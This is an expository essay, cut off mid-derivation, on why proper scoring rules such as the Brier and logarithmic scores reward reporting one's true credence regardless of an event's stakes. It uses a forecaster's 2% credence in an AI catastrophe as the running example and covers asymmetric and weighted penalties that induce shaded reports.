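# Why the stakes of an event should not change its reported probability under a proper scoring rule

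## The question: how likely an event is and how bad it would be

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast with a number, based on the probability the forecaster stated and whether the event happened. Meteorologists use scoring rules to check rain forecasts, economists use them to get people to reveal what they believe, and online forecasting platforms use them to rank their members. Most of these users want the rule to be "proper", which means, roughly, that a forecaster can expect her best score by stating the probability she believes. Neither input measures how much harm the event would do, which can look like an oversight when the event is a disaster.

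A forecaster thinks that an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening by some fixed date. When filling in a survey about that probability, she considers writing 10% "to be on the safe side". What would she be reporting if she wrote 10%?

She believes the chance is 2%, so an answer of 10% would misreport her belief. She may mean that a 2% chance of something this bad deserves as much attention as people usually give to a 10% chance of an ordinary misfortune. That may well be right, but it is a view about how careful people should be, and the survey asked how likely the event is. Nobody reading her answer can tell how much of it reflects likelihood and how much reflects caution, because a calm colleague who puts the chance at one in ten would also write 10%, and a very frightened one who puts it at one in a thousand might too. A planner who then weighs the 10% against the size of the harm,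 as planners should, counts the harm twice.

Thinking about the safe side might lead her to notice that her evidence is thin and that 2% was overconfident. If her belief then moves to 4%, 4% is her honest answer. Her report is doubtful if she still believes 2% and changes only the number she states.

### Terms

The forecaster's *credence*, q, is the probability she actually assigns to the event, here 0.02. Her *report*, r, is the probability she states, which might be 0.02 or 0.10. The *outcome*, y, equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Shading* means reporting a probability above or below one's credence. The *stakes* are how much good or harm the event would do, no matter whom it affects. A forecaster can have the same credence in a shower tomorrow as in the collapse of a country's power grid, even though the stakes are very different.

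The credence q belongs to a particular person. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, object to calling q the "true probability" of the event, since two forecasters can hold different credences about the same event at the same time. A report r is honest if it matches the forecaster's own q, so she can honestly report 2% and still be badly wrong about AI.

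The outcome needs a precise definition, or no one can say whether y is 1 or 0. Wilks explains in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that an American rain probability refers to at least a hundredth of an inch of precipitation at a specific measurement location during the forecast period. He reports that the public and some forecasters have nonetheless misread it from the 1960s to the present. "AI catastrophe" would similarly need a threshold of harm, a date and some test of whether AI was the cause. We assume the survey specifies all three.

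### Two scores, and what a forecaster expects from them

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the report r and the outcome y, (r − y)². If the forecaster reports 10% and no catastrophe happens, she scores 0.10² = 0.01. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened. In this case she assigned 90% to "no catastrophe", so she scores −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

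Both scores are losses, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Some authors use the opposite sign, which makes no substantive difference. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, have the forecaster maximize her score, while Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat the score as a penalty to minimize.

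When she fills in the survey she does not know which score she will get. She can only work out an *expected score*: the score she would get in each outcome, weighted by how probable she thinks that outcome is. In symbols, with S(r, y) for the score,

expected score = q · S(r, 1) + (1 − q) · S(r, 0).

The weights come from q and not from r. Whatever she writes on the form, she still thinks the catastrophe has a 2% chance, and she has to judge her own prospects by that. For the honest report and the shaded one, the numbers are these:

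| | Report 2% | Report 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no catastrophe | 0.0004 | 0.0100 |
| Brier score, catastrophe | 0.9604 | 0.8100 |
| Expected Brier score at credence 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0260 |
| Logarithmic score, no catastrophe | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| Logarithmic score, catastrophe | 3.912 | 2.303 |
| Expected logarithmic score at credence 2% | 0.098 | 0.149 |

The expected Brier score of the shaded report of 10% is 0.02 × 0.81 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0260. Suppose she answers a hundred unrelated questions, has a credence of 2% on each, and two of the hundred events happen. Her Brier scores total 2.60 if she reports 10% every time and 1.96 if she reports 2%, where lower is better.

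The table also shows why shading upwards feels prudent. If the catastrophe happens, the forecaster who said 10% looks less foolish and scores 0.81, which is better than the 0.96 she would have got by reporting her actual credence. Shading improves her score by about 0.150 points if the catastrophe happens and worsens it by about 0.010 points if it doesn't. But she thinks the second case is 49 times as likely. Weighted by her own credence, the expected gain is about 0.003 and the expected loss is about 0.009, roughly three times as large. Shading downwards to 1% is also a mistake, though a slight one at this scale, with an expected Brier score of 0.0197.

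A scoring rule is *proper* if, for every credence, no report has a better expected score than the credence itself. It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but many reasonable-looking rules are not. Jolliffe and Stephenson compare these two with the linear score, which is the absolute difference between report and outcome rather than its square, so lower scores are better. At a credence of 2%, the honest report has an expected linear score of 0.0392, and a report of zero has 0.0200. To get the best expected linear score, a forecaster should round every credence below one half down to zero and every credence above it up to one. This is especially bad when there is a small chance of a very large disaster, because the forecaster would report the disaster as impossible.

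### Where the idea came from

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, described the problem of forecasters who write for the score. By his account, people had argued about how to grade forecasts for more than half a century. One of the main objections to grading was that the forecast with the best score under an arbitrary system might not be the most useful one. A forecaster could ignore the system, or he could choose his forecasts to suit it, by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier explained that the second option was tempting because it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. He wanted a grading scheme that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way. He doubted that one could exist in general, but thought it possible where forecasters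 stated probabilities.

Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps for both classes, "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the (r − y)² used above. Doubling every score does not change which report is best. He tried the formula on ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who could not tell the occasions apart and wrote 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and writing 20% every time would have given 0.44. Brier wrote that a forecaster who hoped to beat the system by writing only zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". The Bureau's short-range forecasting section had been trying the score on six-hour precipitation forecasts for several months. Some of the staff disliked it at first, partly, Brier thought, because they saw from it how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

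Brier's short demonstration concerned frequencies. It showed which single number is best to repeat over a series of occasions. A catastrophe that can happen only once needs a version stated in terms of belief. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety in its present form, in 1956, and trace the logarithmic score to I. J. Good in 1952. The Weather Bureau made rain probabilities an official nationwide product in 1965. Wilks says the great merit of this format is that it separates the forecaster's job from that of the people who decide what to do about the weather. Both scores are now used well outside meteorology. Among the large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

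Meteorologists kept Brier's word "hedging" but gave it a narrower meaning than it has in ordinary speech. Wilson and Ebert compare the two meanings. In everyday use, to hedge is to avoid committing oneself, so any probability strictly between 0 and 100% is a hedge. The meteorologist Allan Murphy defined hedging as any difference between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast she issues. In Wilson and Ebert's example, a forecaster believes 50% and issues 20%. A forecaster who thinks rain is 50% likely but announces flatly that it will rain has also hedged in Murphy's sense, even though she has committed herself completely. In the AI case, 2% is the unhedged answer, however non-committal it may sound, and 10% is the hedged one. From here on, this report uses "shading" for Murphy's sense, because that word doesn't suggest vagueness.

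Murphy (1991), in *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events*, discusses the match between forecasters' judgments and their forecasts of rare and severe weather. The paper also discusses overforecasting, which means forecasting such events more often, or with higher probabilities, than their actual frequency supports.

*Playing the score*, by Jolliffe, quotes two answers to whether a forecaster should hedge, both from the same 1967 paper by Murphy and Edward Epstein. The first is that a meteorologist should not hedge, because her probabilities should express her true beliefs. The second is that a meteorologist whom others grade by a particular score can and should be expected to hedge if that improves her grade. Jolliffe finds both positions plausible and reconciles them by allowing only proper scores, which hedging cannot improve. A forecaster can still hedge under a proper score,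 but she has no reward for doing so, because the probability she believes is also the one she should report to score well. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, describe a broad consensus across disciplines that rules for scoring probabilistic forecasts should be proper.

### The claim and its two conditions

The claim can now be put exactly. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the report with the best expected score is the forecaster's credence, and the stakes of the event do not change that report, so long as two conditions hold:

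1. A unit of score is worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens.
2. The report brings her nothing except the score.

If both hold, the forecaster with a credence of 2% should report 2%, whether the event is an AI catastrophe or afternoon rain. This is a claim about what she should report given her credence, not about whether that credence is reasonable, and it doesn't justify complacency about a 2% risk.

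The first condition requires a point of score to be worth as much to her if the catastrophe happens as if it doesn't. This can hold even if she dreads the catastrophe more than anything else. The condition fails when the event changes the value of the points. Suppose the survey pays her for accuracy, and a catastrophe would leave her so poor that every point mattered ten times as much. The insurance described above would then be worth about 0.030 to her, while the premium would still be 0.009. She would do better to report 10% than 2%, even though her belief had not changed.

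The second condition fails when somebody other than the scorer reacts to the number. A minister may read it and fund safety research, or a newspaper may find it after a disaster and ask why she said only 2%. She is then choosing her report for its effects as well as its score, and the scoring rule's reward for honesty may be too small to outweigh those effects.

Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that what an expert wants can affect the probability she states, either through the explicit or implicit payoffs attached to the elicitation or through whatever else she stands to gain or lose from the event. Both can happen with an honest expert and a well-built scoring rule, so the claim that stakes should not change the reported probability must include its conditions.

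The next section proves the claim with both conditions in place, and the later sections drop them one at a time. In those later cases, a scorer may penalize misses more heavily than false alarms. The forecaster may own shares that the event would make worthless, or there may be nobody left to pay her if it happens. She may also fear blame, hope to sway her readers, or want to finish first in a contest, where maximizing her expected score may not maximize her chance of winning.

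## Why the best report is the credence

A proof that a forecaster's best report is her credence has to cover every possible report and every credence. Even if 2% scores better than 10%, some third number might score better than both. For the two common scores, the proof needs only school algebra and one derivative. The proof assumes both of the conditions set out above.

### The Brier score

If the event happens, a forecaster who reports r loses (1 − r)², and she gives that case a weight of q, her credence. If it doesn't happen, she loses r², and she gives that case a weight of 1 − q. Her expected loss is

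q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q.

Adding and subtracting q² puts this in a more useful form:

r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report r appears only in the squared term, which is never negative and is zero only when r = q. The expected loss is therefore smallest when she reports her credence.

The leftover term, q(1 − q), is the loss she expects even when she is honest, and no choice of report can reduce it. It is 0.0196 at a credence of 2% and is largest, at 0.25, when her credence is 50% and she is most unsure what will happen.

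The squared term is the expected penalty for reporting something other than the credence. Reporting 10% at a credence of 2% adds 0.08² = 0.0064, which is the difference between the expected scores of 0.0260 and 0.0196 calculated earlier. The penalty depends only on the distance between report and credence, so reporting 58% at a credence of 50% also adds 0.0064, even though 10% is five times 2% and 58% is only 1.16 times 50%. Small exaggerations add very little. Reporting 3% at a credence of 2% adds 0.0001, so even a slight reward for exaggerating from some other source would outweigh the penalty.

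### The logarithmic score

Under the logarithmic score the forecaster loses −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Her expected loss is

−q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r).

To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to r and set the result to zero:

−q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r) = 0.

Multiplying through by r(1 − r) gives q(1 − r) = (1 − q)r. Both sides contain −qr, and cancelling it leaves r = q. The derivative is negative for reports below q and positive for reports above it, so this is a minimum. (At a credence of exactly 0 or 1 the derivative is never zero, and the best report is that endpoint itself.)

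Here the price of shading is the difference between her expected loss at r and at q:

q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence and use it to measure how far apart two probability distributions are. It is about 0.051 when the credence is 2% and the report is 10%.

Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic score penalizes equal errors above and below the credence differently. At a credence of 2%, reporting 3% raises the expected loss by about 0.0019, and reporting 1% raises it by about 0.0039. Reporting zero makes the expected loss infinite, because the forecaster thinks the event has some chance of happening and her loss would be infinite if it did. The expected loss already includes the heavier penalty for low reports and is still lowest at 2%, so the asymmetry gives her no reason to report a higher number. It matters only if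 she can't report 2%. If the form offered just 1% and 3%, she should tick 3% under the logarithmic score but could tick either under the Brier score.

### Every proper rule, on one graph

A graph shows why honesty is best under these two rules and every other proper rule. For now, we flip the sign and treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. The Brier reward is −(r − y)².

The forecaster's expected reward from a fixed report is a straight line when plotted against her credence, because it is an average weighted by credence. A report of 10%, for example, earns −0.01 if the event doesn't happen and −0.81 if it does, so its line runs from −0.01 at credence 0 to −0.81 at credence 1. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) uses this linearity to treat scoring rules together with a wider family of problems in which someone has to be given a reason to tell the truth.

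Every report has its own line. The line for 2% starts higher than the line for 10%, at −0.0004, and ends lower, at −0.9604. The two lines cross at a credence of 6%. A forecaster who could report only 2% or 10% should therefore report 2% if their credence is below 6% and 10% if it is above.

The forecaster chooses a line by choosing a report. Her credence fixes her position on the horizontal axis, so she wants the line that is highest at that position.

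If we draw the lines for all possible reports, their upper edge under the Brier score is the curve −q(1 − q), which falls from zero at both ends to −0.25 in the middle. This curve is *convex*, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. A convex curve also never passes below any of its tangents, the straight lines that just touch it. Each report's line is a tangent that touches the curve where the credence equals the report. At a credence of 2%, the line for 2% therefore touches the curve, and every other line is below it. The line for 10% is 0.0064 below the curve there, which is again the expected score lost by shading the report.

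Anyone can build a proper scoring rule by running this in reverse. Draw a convex curve G. When the forecaster reports r, take the tangent at r and pay her its height at the right-hand edge of the graph if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge if it doesn't. With G′(r) for the slope of the curve at r, Gneiting and Raftery give the two payments as

reward if the event happens = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

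reward if it does not = G(r) − rG′(r).

The curve −r(1 − r) produces the Brier score, and r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) produces the logarithmic score. Any other convex curve also makes honest reporting best, because a tangent meets the curve at the point where it is drawn and never rises above it.

The converse also holds, so every proper rule comes from a convex function. Under a proper rule the honest report is at least as good as any other at every credence, so the expected reward for honesty is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, one for each report. This edge is convex because, at any credence between two others, it meets one of the lines. That line is no higher than the edge at the two outer credences, so at the middle one it can't be above the chord that joins the edge at those two points. Border gives the whole proof in about a page of *Convexity and incentive design*, a set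 of lecture notes for economists, and calls it "surprisingly easy".

A rule is strictly proper only if its curve has no straight stretches. Gneiting and Raftery's example of a rule that is not strictly proper is the zero-one score, which gives one point if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens. Its curve is a V with the tip at 50%. A forecaster with a credence of 2% expects 0.98 points from any report below 50%, so she expects the same score whether she reports 2%, 10% or 40%.

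The linear score, which rewards rounding to 0 or 1, fails more badly. All its lines cross at one point, where the credence is 50%. Away from that point, only the two steepest lines, for reports of 0 and 1, reach the upper edge.

McCarthy published the characterization in 1956 without a proof. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalized it using convex analysis. Leonard Savage published a version in the same year but described one of his formulas as "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery later made it rigorous. Their theorem also covers forecasts of quantities such as tomorrow's temperature, where the forecaster states a whole distribution. Border writes that people usually credit Brier with showing in 1950 that strictly proper rules exist, but he finds Brier's argument hard to follow.

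Under any proper scoring rule, reporting your credence gives the best expected score, but the expected loss from reporting something else depends on the rule. Under the Brier score, the loss is the same whether you believe 2% and report 10% or believe 10% and report 2%. Under the logarithmic score, it is about 0.051 in the first case and about 0.084 in the second. Gneiting and Raftery credit Savage with showing that a loss that is the same in both directions must be proportional to the squared difference between credence and report, as it is under the Brier score.

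### Adding the harm

So far the only thing the forecaster could lose was score. Suppose now that the event would also do her, or the people she cares about, a harm H, which she measures in points of score and which doesn't depend on what she reported. Her loss if the event happens is now (1 − r)² + H. Her expected total loss becomes

(r − q)² + q(1 − q) + qH.

The new term, qH, contains her credence and the size of the harm. It doesn't contain r. The stakes therefore raise her expected loss by the same amount for every report she could make, and the order of the reports stays as it was. With a credence of 2% and a harm of 1,000,000 points:

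| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 20,000 | 20,000.0196 |
| 10% | 0.0260 | 20,000 | 20,000.0260 |
| 20% | 0.0520 | 20,000 | 20,000.0520 |

The best report is still the credence if the harm is a billion points, or if it is a benefit instead. On the graph, the harm tilts every line downwards by the same amount, and the upper edge tilts with them. Each line still touches the edge where the credence equals that line's report.

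Expected harm should be computed from the forecaster's credence, not from her report. If she believes the chance is 2%, she expects 20,000 points of harm, whatever she reports. Reporting 10% and multiplying it by H gives 100,000 points, but the larger figure doesn't reflect any greater danger. If the harm really did grow with r, she could reduce it just by reporting zero.

The only difference between reporting 2% and reporting 10% is 0.0064 points, in favour of 2%. That is tiny compared with a total of 20,000, and a person facing a catastrophe may care very little about her Brier score. But the 20,000 is the same in every row, so it gives her no reason to pick one row over another.

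The cancellation also occurs with scoring rules other than the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel call it "inconsequential" to add any amount that depends only on the outcome, and they treat two rules that differ in this way as equivalent. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) include an arbitrary constant for each outcome in their formula for the logarithmic rule. Setting the constant for "catastrophe" to minus a million reproduces the forecaster's situation in the table, with the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score.

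Waghmare and Ziegel require the added amount to have a finite expectation. For someone who regards human extinction as infinitely bad, all three totals in the table would be infinite, so the forecaster could not use them to rank the reports. She can avoid this problem by comparing reports one outcome at a time, as she did earlier with 2% and 10%, and then weighting the differences by her credence. Within each outcome the harm is the same for every report, so H never enters the sum.

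The harm cancels only if her report also leaves the chance of the event unchanged. Border states the result for a "risk neutral" forecaster, one who cares only about her average score. A risk-averse forecaster cannot simply add the harm to her score.

### A question that counts a hundredfold

The organizers of a forecasting tournament might want the stakes to matter, and announce that the question about AI catastrophe will count a hundred times as much as the question about rain. The expected Brier score becomes

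100(r − q)² + 100q(1 − q).

At a credence of 2%, reports of 2%, 10% and 20% now have expected scores of 1.96, 2.60 and 5.20. The best report is still 2%, just as it was on Brier's doubled scale. Reporting 10% instead used to add 0.0064 points to the expected score and now adds 0.64. A heavier weight for important questions therefore gives forecasters more reason to state what they believe, even though some may take "this one really matters" as a request for a cautious number.

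The multiplier also sets how much a forecaster can earn by knowing more. The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* makes this point about prediction markets that pay traders by a logarithmic rule multiplied by a constant. A trader's best report is her belief whatever the constant is, but the constant determines how much a unit of information about the question is worth to her.

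The hundredfold weight cancels only if the organizers apply it whether or not the catastrophe happens. If they applied it only when the catastrophe happened, the best report would no longer equal the forecaster's credence.

### Honest reports and accurate ones

These proofs take the credence q as given and show that the report should equal it, whatever q is and however the forecaster arrived at it. Suppose one forecaster arrives at 2% after a year of reading, and another believes the first number that comes into her head, which is also 2%. Under a proper score, both do best by reporting 2%.

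A scoring formula can't show whether a credence follows from the evidence, because that depends on the reasoning behind it. *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* recounts how the statistician José Bernardo distinguished the belief a scientist reports from the belief that inference justifies. His definition of a proper reward assumes that the scientist has already updated her earlier beliefs correctly on the experimental data and only has to decide whether to report the result honestly. A real survey respondent may not have followed the evidence.

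A credence can follow the available evidence and still be inaccurate. If companies publish few of their near misses with AI systems, a careful reader of the public record might arrive at a credence of 2% when the full record would have supported 10%. Her report would be too low even though she reasoned soundly and reported honestly.

Suppose she has a credence of 2% in each of a hundred unrelated events, and ten of them happen. Her honest reports have a total Brier score of 9.64. If she had raised each report to 10%, she would have had a better score of 9.00. The proof still holds because it concerns the score she could expect when she made her reports, and at that time she expected about two events. If she had had good reason to expect ten, her credence should have been 10%, and then reporting 10% would have been honest.

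A run of forecasts like this can show that she is poorly *calibrated*. Gneiting and Raftery define calibration as statistical consistency between forecasts and observations, and they stress that it is a joint property of the two, so nobody can judge it from the forecasts alone. A single event is also weak evidence of calibration. If she gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance and it happens, she gets a bad score, but she may still be well calibrated, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

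High stakes do give the forecaster a reason to investigate further before she reports. If ministers will use her answer to decide how much to spend, it may be worth another month of work to find out whether 2% is right. The stakes can legitimately affect her report in this way, because any change in the report comes from a change in her credence. She can't know beforehand which way her credence will move, because if she were confident that another month of reading would raise it to 10%, she should raise it now.

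Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a study would lower her credence to 1% and a 20% chance that it would raise it to 6%. The average of these is 2%, which matches her current credence. The study will probably lower her credence, so she can't count on it to move her report toward the safe side. It still improves her expected Brier score, from 0.0196 to 0.0192. Because the curve on the graph is convex, she can never expect to score worse by learning more before she reports. But the improvement here is only 0.0004 points, which is a small gain for a month's work. Weighting the score a hundredfold would make it 0.04.

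Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, ask which proper rule gives a forecaster the most reason to do such work. They keep all scores within a fixed range, since otherwise an organizer could strengthen the incentive without limit by multiplying every score. For a single yes-or-no event, the best curve is a V with its tip at the forecaster's starting credence. If that credence is 2%, such a rule could give her one point if she reports more than 2% and the event happens, and one forty-ninth of a point if she reports 2% or less and it doesn't. The study would raise her expected score by about 0.008 points, some twenty times as much as under the Brier score. But the rule gives the same score for a report of 3% as for one of 90%, so it does little to reveal what she found. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule makes the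 result strictly proper, with almost no loss of incentive for effort.

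## Asymmetric scores: which keep honesty best and which do not

The organizers of a forecasting tournament may want scores to reflect their view that missing a catastrophe is much worse than raising a false alarm. They could multiply a forecaster's loss by ten whenever the catastrophe happens, but then a forecaster who believes the probability is 2% would do best by reporting about 17%. Or they could choose a proper rule that penalizes understating a small risk more than overstating it by the same amount, and her best report would still be 2%. Both methods can be called an "asymmetric penalty", so she can't tell from that phrase alone whether to report what she believes.

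### Multiplying the loss when the event happens

Suppose the organizers use the Brier score, but multiply it by k if the event happens and leave it alone if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected loss is

kq(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r².

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives kq(1 − r) = (1 − q)r, or

r/(1 − r) = k · q/(1 − q).

The fraction q/(1 − q) is the *odds* of the event. A credence of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The odds of her best report are k times the odds she believes, so k is an *odds multiplier*. Written as a probability, her best report is

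r = kq/(kq + 1 − q).

With k = 10, her odds of 1 to 49 become 10 to 49, a probability of 17%. With k = 100, they become 100 to 49, or 67%.

| Credence | Best report, k = 10 | Best report, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 2% | 16.9% | 67.1% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

With k = 100, a forecaster whose credence is 2% expects a loss of 1.92 if she reports it and 0.66 if she reports 67%, so she has a strong incentive to shade her report. If the organizers worried about false alarms instead and set k = 0.1, her best report would be 0.2%.

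Nothing here depends on the Brier score. For any scoring rule S, the weighted expected loss is kq · S(r, 1) + (1 − q) · S(r, 0). Divide it by kq + 1 − q, which doesn't contain r and so can't change which report is best. The result is

p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0), where p = kq/(kq + 1 − q).

This is the expected loss, under the unweighted rule, of somebody whose credence is p. If the rule is strictly proper, that person does best by reporting p, so our forecaster does too, even though she believes q. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, prove a version for any number of outcomes. When each outcome has its own weight, the forecaster gets the best report by multiplying each outcome's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to sum to one.

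### Undoing the multiplier

A reader who knows k can work backwards from the report to the credence:

q = r/(r + k(1 − r)).

With k = 100, a report of 67.1% converts back to a belief of 2%. An outcome-weighted score therefore loses no information if every forecaster responds to it perfectly and every reader knows the multiplier.

Those are demanding assumptions. A reader who thinks k is 50 when it is really 100 will take a report of 67% to mean a credence of 3.9%. If a forecaster ignores the multiplier and writes 2%, a reader who corrects for it will infer a credence of 0.02%. Rounding also loses more information than usual, because a large k pushes most reports close to 100%. With k = 100, a report of 99%, rounded to the nearest percent, could come from any credence between about 40% and 67%.

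The reader also has to convert each report back to a credence before averaging. Suppose two forecasters with credences of 2% and 50% report 67% and 99%. Their average report is 83%, which converts back to 4.7%, but their average credence is 26%.

The organizers could avoid this by doing the conversion themselves. They would ask for r, compute kr/(kr + 1 − r), and apply the weighted loss to the result. The forecaster wants the result to be kq/(kq + 1 − q), and she gets that by reporting q. So a proper rule can include a tenfold or hundredfold penalty for disasters, provided the organizers apply it to the converted report and not to r.

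Engineers often weight a model's training loss in this way, so machine learning offers a practical test. Autor and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and other conditions in chest X-rays. They trained one version with cases of the chosen condition weighted 99 to 1, and another without weights, whose probabilities they converted afterwards with the formula above. The unweighted version did better even on the weighted loss, which the weighted version had been trained to minimize. For pneumonia, its average loss over five runs was 0.749, against 0.805 for the weighted version, and its worst run had a lower loss than the weighted version's best. The improvement was 4.5% for an enlarged heart and only 1.4% for infiltration, a shadow on the lung.

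Autor and colleagues explain the result by how much learning improves the model's score. With weights of 99 to 1, its best prediction is about 92% for a patient whose chance of pneumonia is 10% and 99% for one whose chance is 50%. Because both predictions are high, telling such patients apart improves the score only slightly over most of the range. Near a probability of zero, the weights make telling patients apart improve the score more, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted training might be better where early learning is very easy. The experiment concerns computer models that learn by small adjustments, so it is only suggestive about people, but it counts against the hope that a heavy penalty for misses at least makes forecasters study the danger more closely.

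The inflated probabilities can also do harm when nobody converts them back. A rare illness supplies few training cases, and some modellers try to correct this by rebalancing the data. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested such corrections on logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The corrected models were no better at ranking patients by risk, and they strongly and systematically overestimated the probability of the rare outcome. The problem grew as the outcome became rarer. If 2% of patients have an illness and the modeller reweights the data until half the cases are ill, the odds multiplier k is 49, and a patient whose true risk is 2% gets a prediction of 50%. In the paper's example of an ovarian tumour, a doctor who trusts an inflated risk of cancer may send the patient for specialized surgery too readily.

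### Grading only the disasters

The multiplier has no upper limit. If the organizers grade a forecast only when the catastrophe happens, there is no penalty for a false alarm, so anyone who thinks the catastrophe is possible should expect the best score from reporting 100%. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022), which deals with high-impact weather, calls this approach "seemingly intuitive" and warns that it encourages forecasters to always predict the event.

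The public often judges forecasters by such a rule, though hardly any tournament would adopt one on purpose. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the attention given to economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and the trial of Italian seismologists after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. People looked back at these forecasts because a disaster had happened, and they rarely check for false alarms when none has.

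Lerch and colleagues ran a simulation to see how badly this can mislead. They generated 10,000 values of a quantity that was partly predictable and partly noise. One forecaster, whom they call "perfect", knew the predictable part and stated the correct distribution. Another, the "extremist", knew just as much but always shifted her forecast upwards by 2.5 times the quantity's standard deviation. They scored both with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up a forecaster's Brier scores on every question of the form "will the quantity be at most z?" Lower scores are better. Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster scored 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the cases in which the quantity landed in its top 5%, the extremist did better, scoring 0.79 to the perfect forecaster's 0.96.

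The extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster on extreme cases only when the quantity is hard enough to predict. When there is little noise, the perfect forecaster scores better on those cases too. Catastrophic risks from AI are presumably closer to the noisy case.

A proper score can still emphasize extremes. Lerch and colleagues rescored the same forecasts using only the questions about high values, those with z above the top-5% mark. They counted these questions in all 10,000 cases, whatever the quantity turned out to be. Under this score, the perfect forecaster got 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. This weighting is like making the AI question count a hundredfold whatever the outcome.

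The benefit of such weighting is less clear. Lerch and colleagues found that their weighted rules were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was correct, and that the plain logarithmic score was often the best. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighted rules can be useful to someone who cares only about a particular region, because a forecast may do well there and poorly elsewhere. *Weighted scoring rules* (2023) notes that two imperfect forecasts can swap ranks when the weights change, even though the true distribution still ranks best under both sets of weights.

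### Even-handed penalties can fail too

A penalty can treat misses and false alarms identically and still be improper. Suppose the organizers think that large errors deserve harsher treatment than the Brier score gives them, so they cube the gap between report and outcome instead of squaring it. The expected loss is q(1 − r)³ + (1 − q)r³, and setting its derivative to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = √(q/(1 − q)).

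At a credence of 2% the odds are 1 to 49, and taking the square root gives 1 to 7. Her best report is therefore 12.5%, even though nobody has asked her to be cautious or given the catastrophe extra weight. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, check every power of the gap and find that only the square is proper.

The linear score fails in the opposite direction, and adding an outcome weight to it doesn't produce the odds multiplier. The expected loss becomes kq(1 − r) + (1 − q)r, a straight line in r, so the best report is always 0 or 100%, except at the switching point, where every report does equally well. At a credence of 2%, she should report 0 if k is 10 and 100% if k is 100, switching at k = 49. A reader can't recover her credence from the report, because a report of 100% shows only that it is above 1/(1 + k).

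Under that weighted linear score, the forecaster is in effect answering yes or no to whether the event is likely enough to act on, given that a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm. One answer reveals very little about her credence, but her answers for every possible k would reveal it completely. Using any proper scoring rule amounts to asking her the question for every k at once.

### A proper score as a sum of decisions

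In *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015) imagine a storm forecast for a coastal town. A fisherman might stay ashore if the stated probability of a storm is above 25%, because being caught at sea is worse than losing a day's catch. A restaurant owner, who expects fewer customers if a storm keeps tourists away, might cut her staff only if the probability is above 75%.

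Let c be a decision maker's threshold, the probability above which he acts. We can scale his losses so that he loses c from a false alarm, 1 − c from a miss, and nothing from a correct decision. The fisherman loses 0.25 from a false alarm and 0.75 from a miss, three times as much. If the probability of a storm is q, he expects to lose c(1 − q) by acting and (1 − c)q by waiting, so acting has the smaller expected loss exactly when q is greater than c.

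Now suppose that a town contains people with every possible threshold, and that they all take the forecaster's report at face value. She believes 2% and reports 10%. Anyone with a threshold below 2% acts on either number, and anyone with a threshold above 10% waits on either number. The people in between act, although by her own lights they should wait. Each of them loses an expected

c(1 − q) − (1 − c)q = c − q.

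For a person with a threshold of 5%, that is 0.03. If her report is too low, people with thresholds between her report and her credence wait when they should act, and each loses q − c. No one in the town gains from a misreport in either direction.

Suppose, then, that her score is the town's total loss, with some people counted more heavily than others. Write w(c) for the weight on people with threshold c. If the storm comes, the people who waited bear the loss, and if it stays away, the people who acted do:

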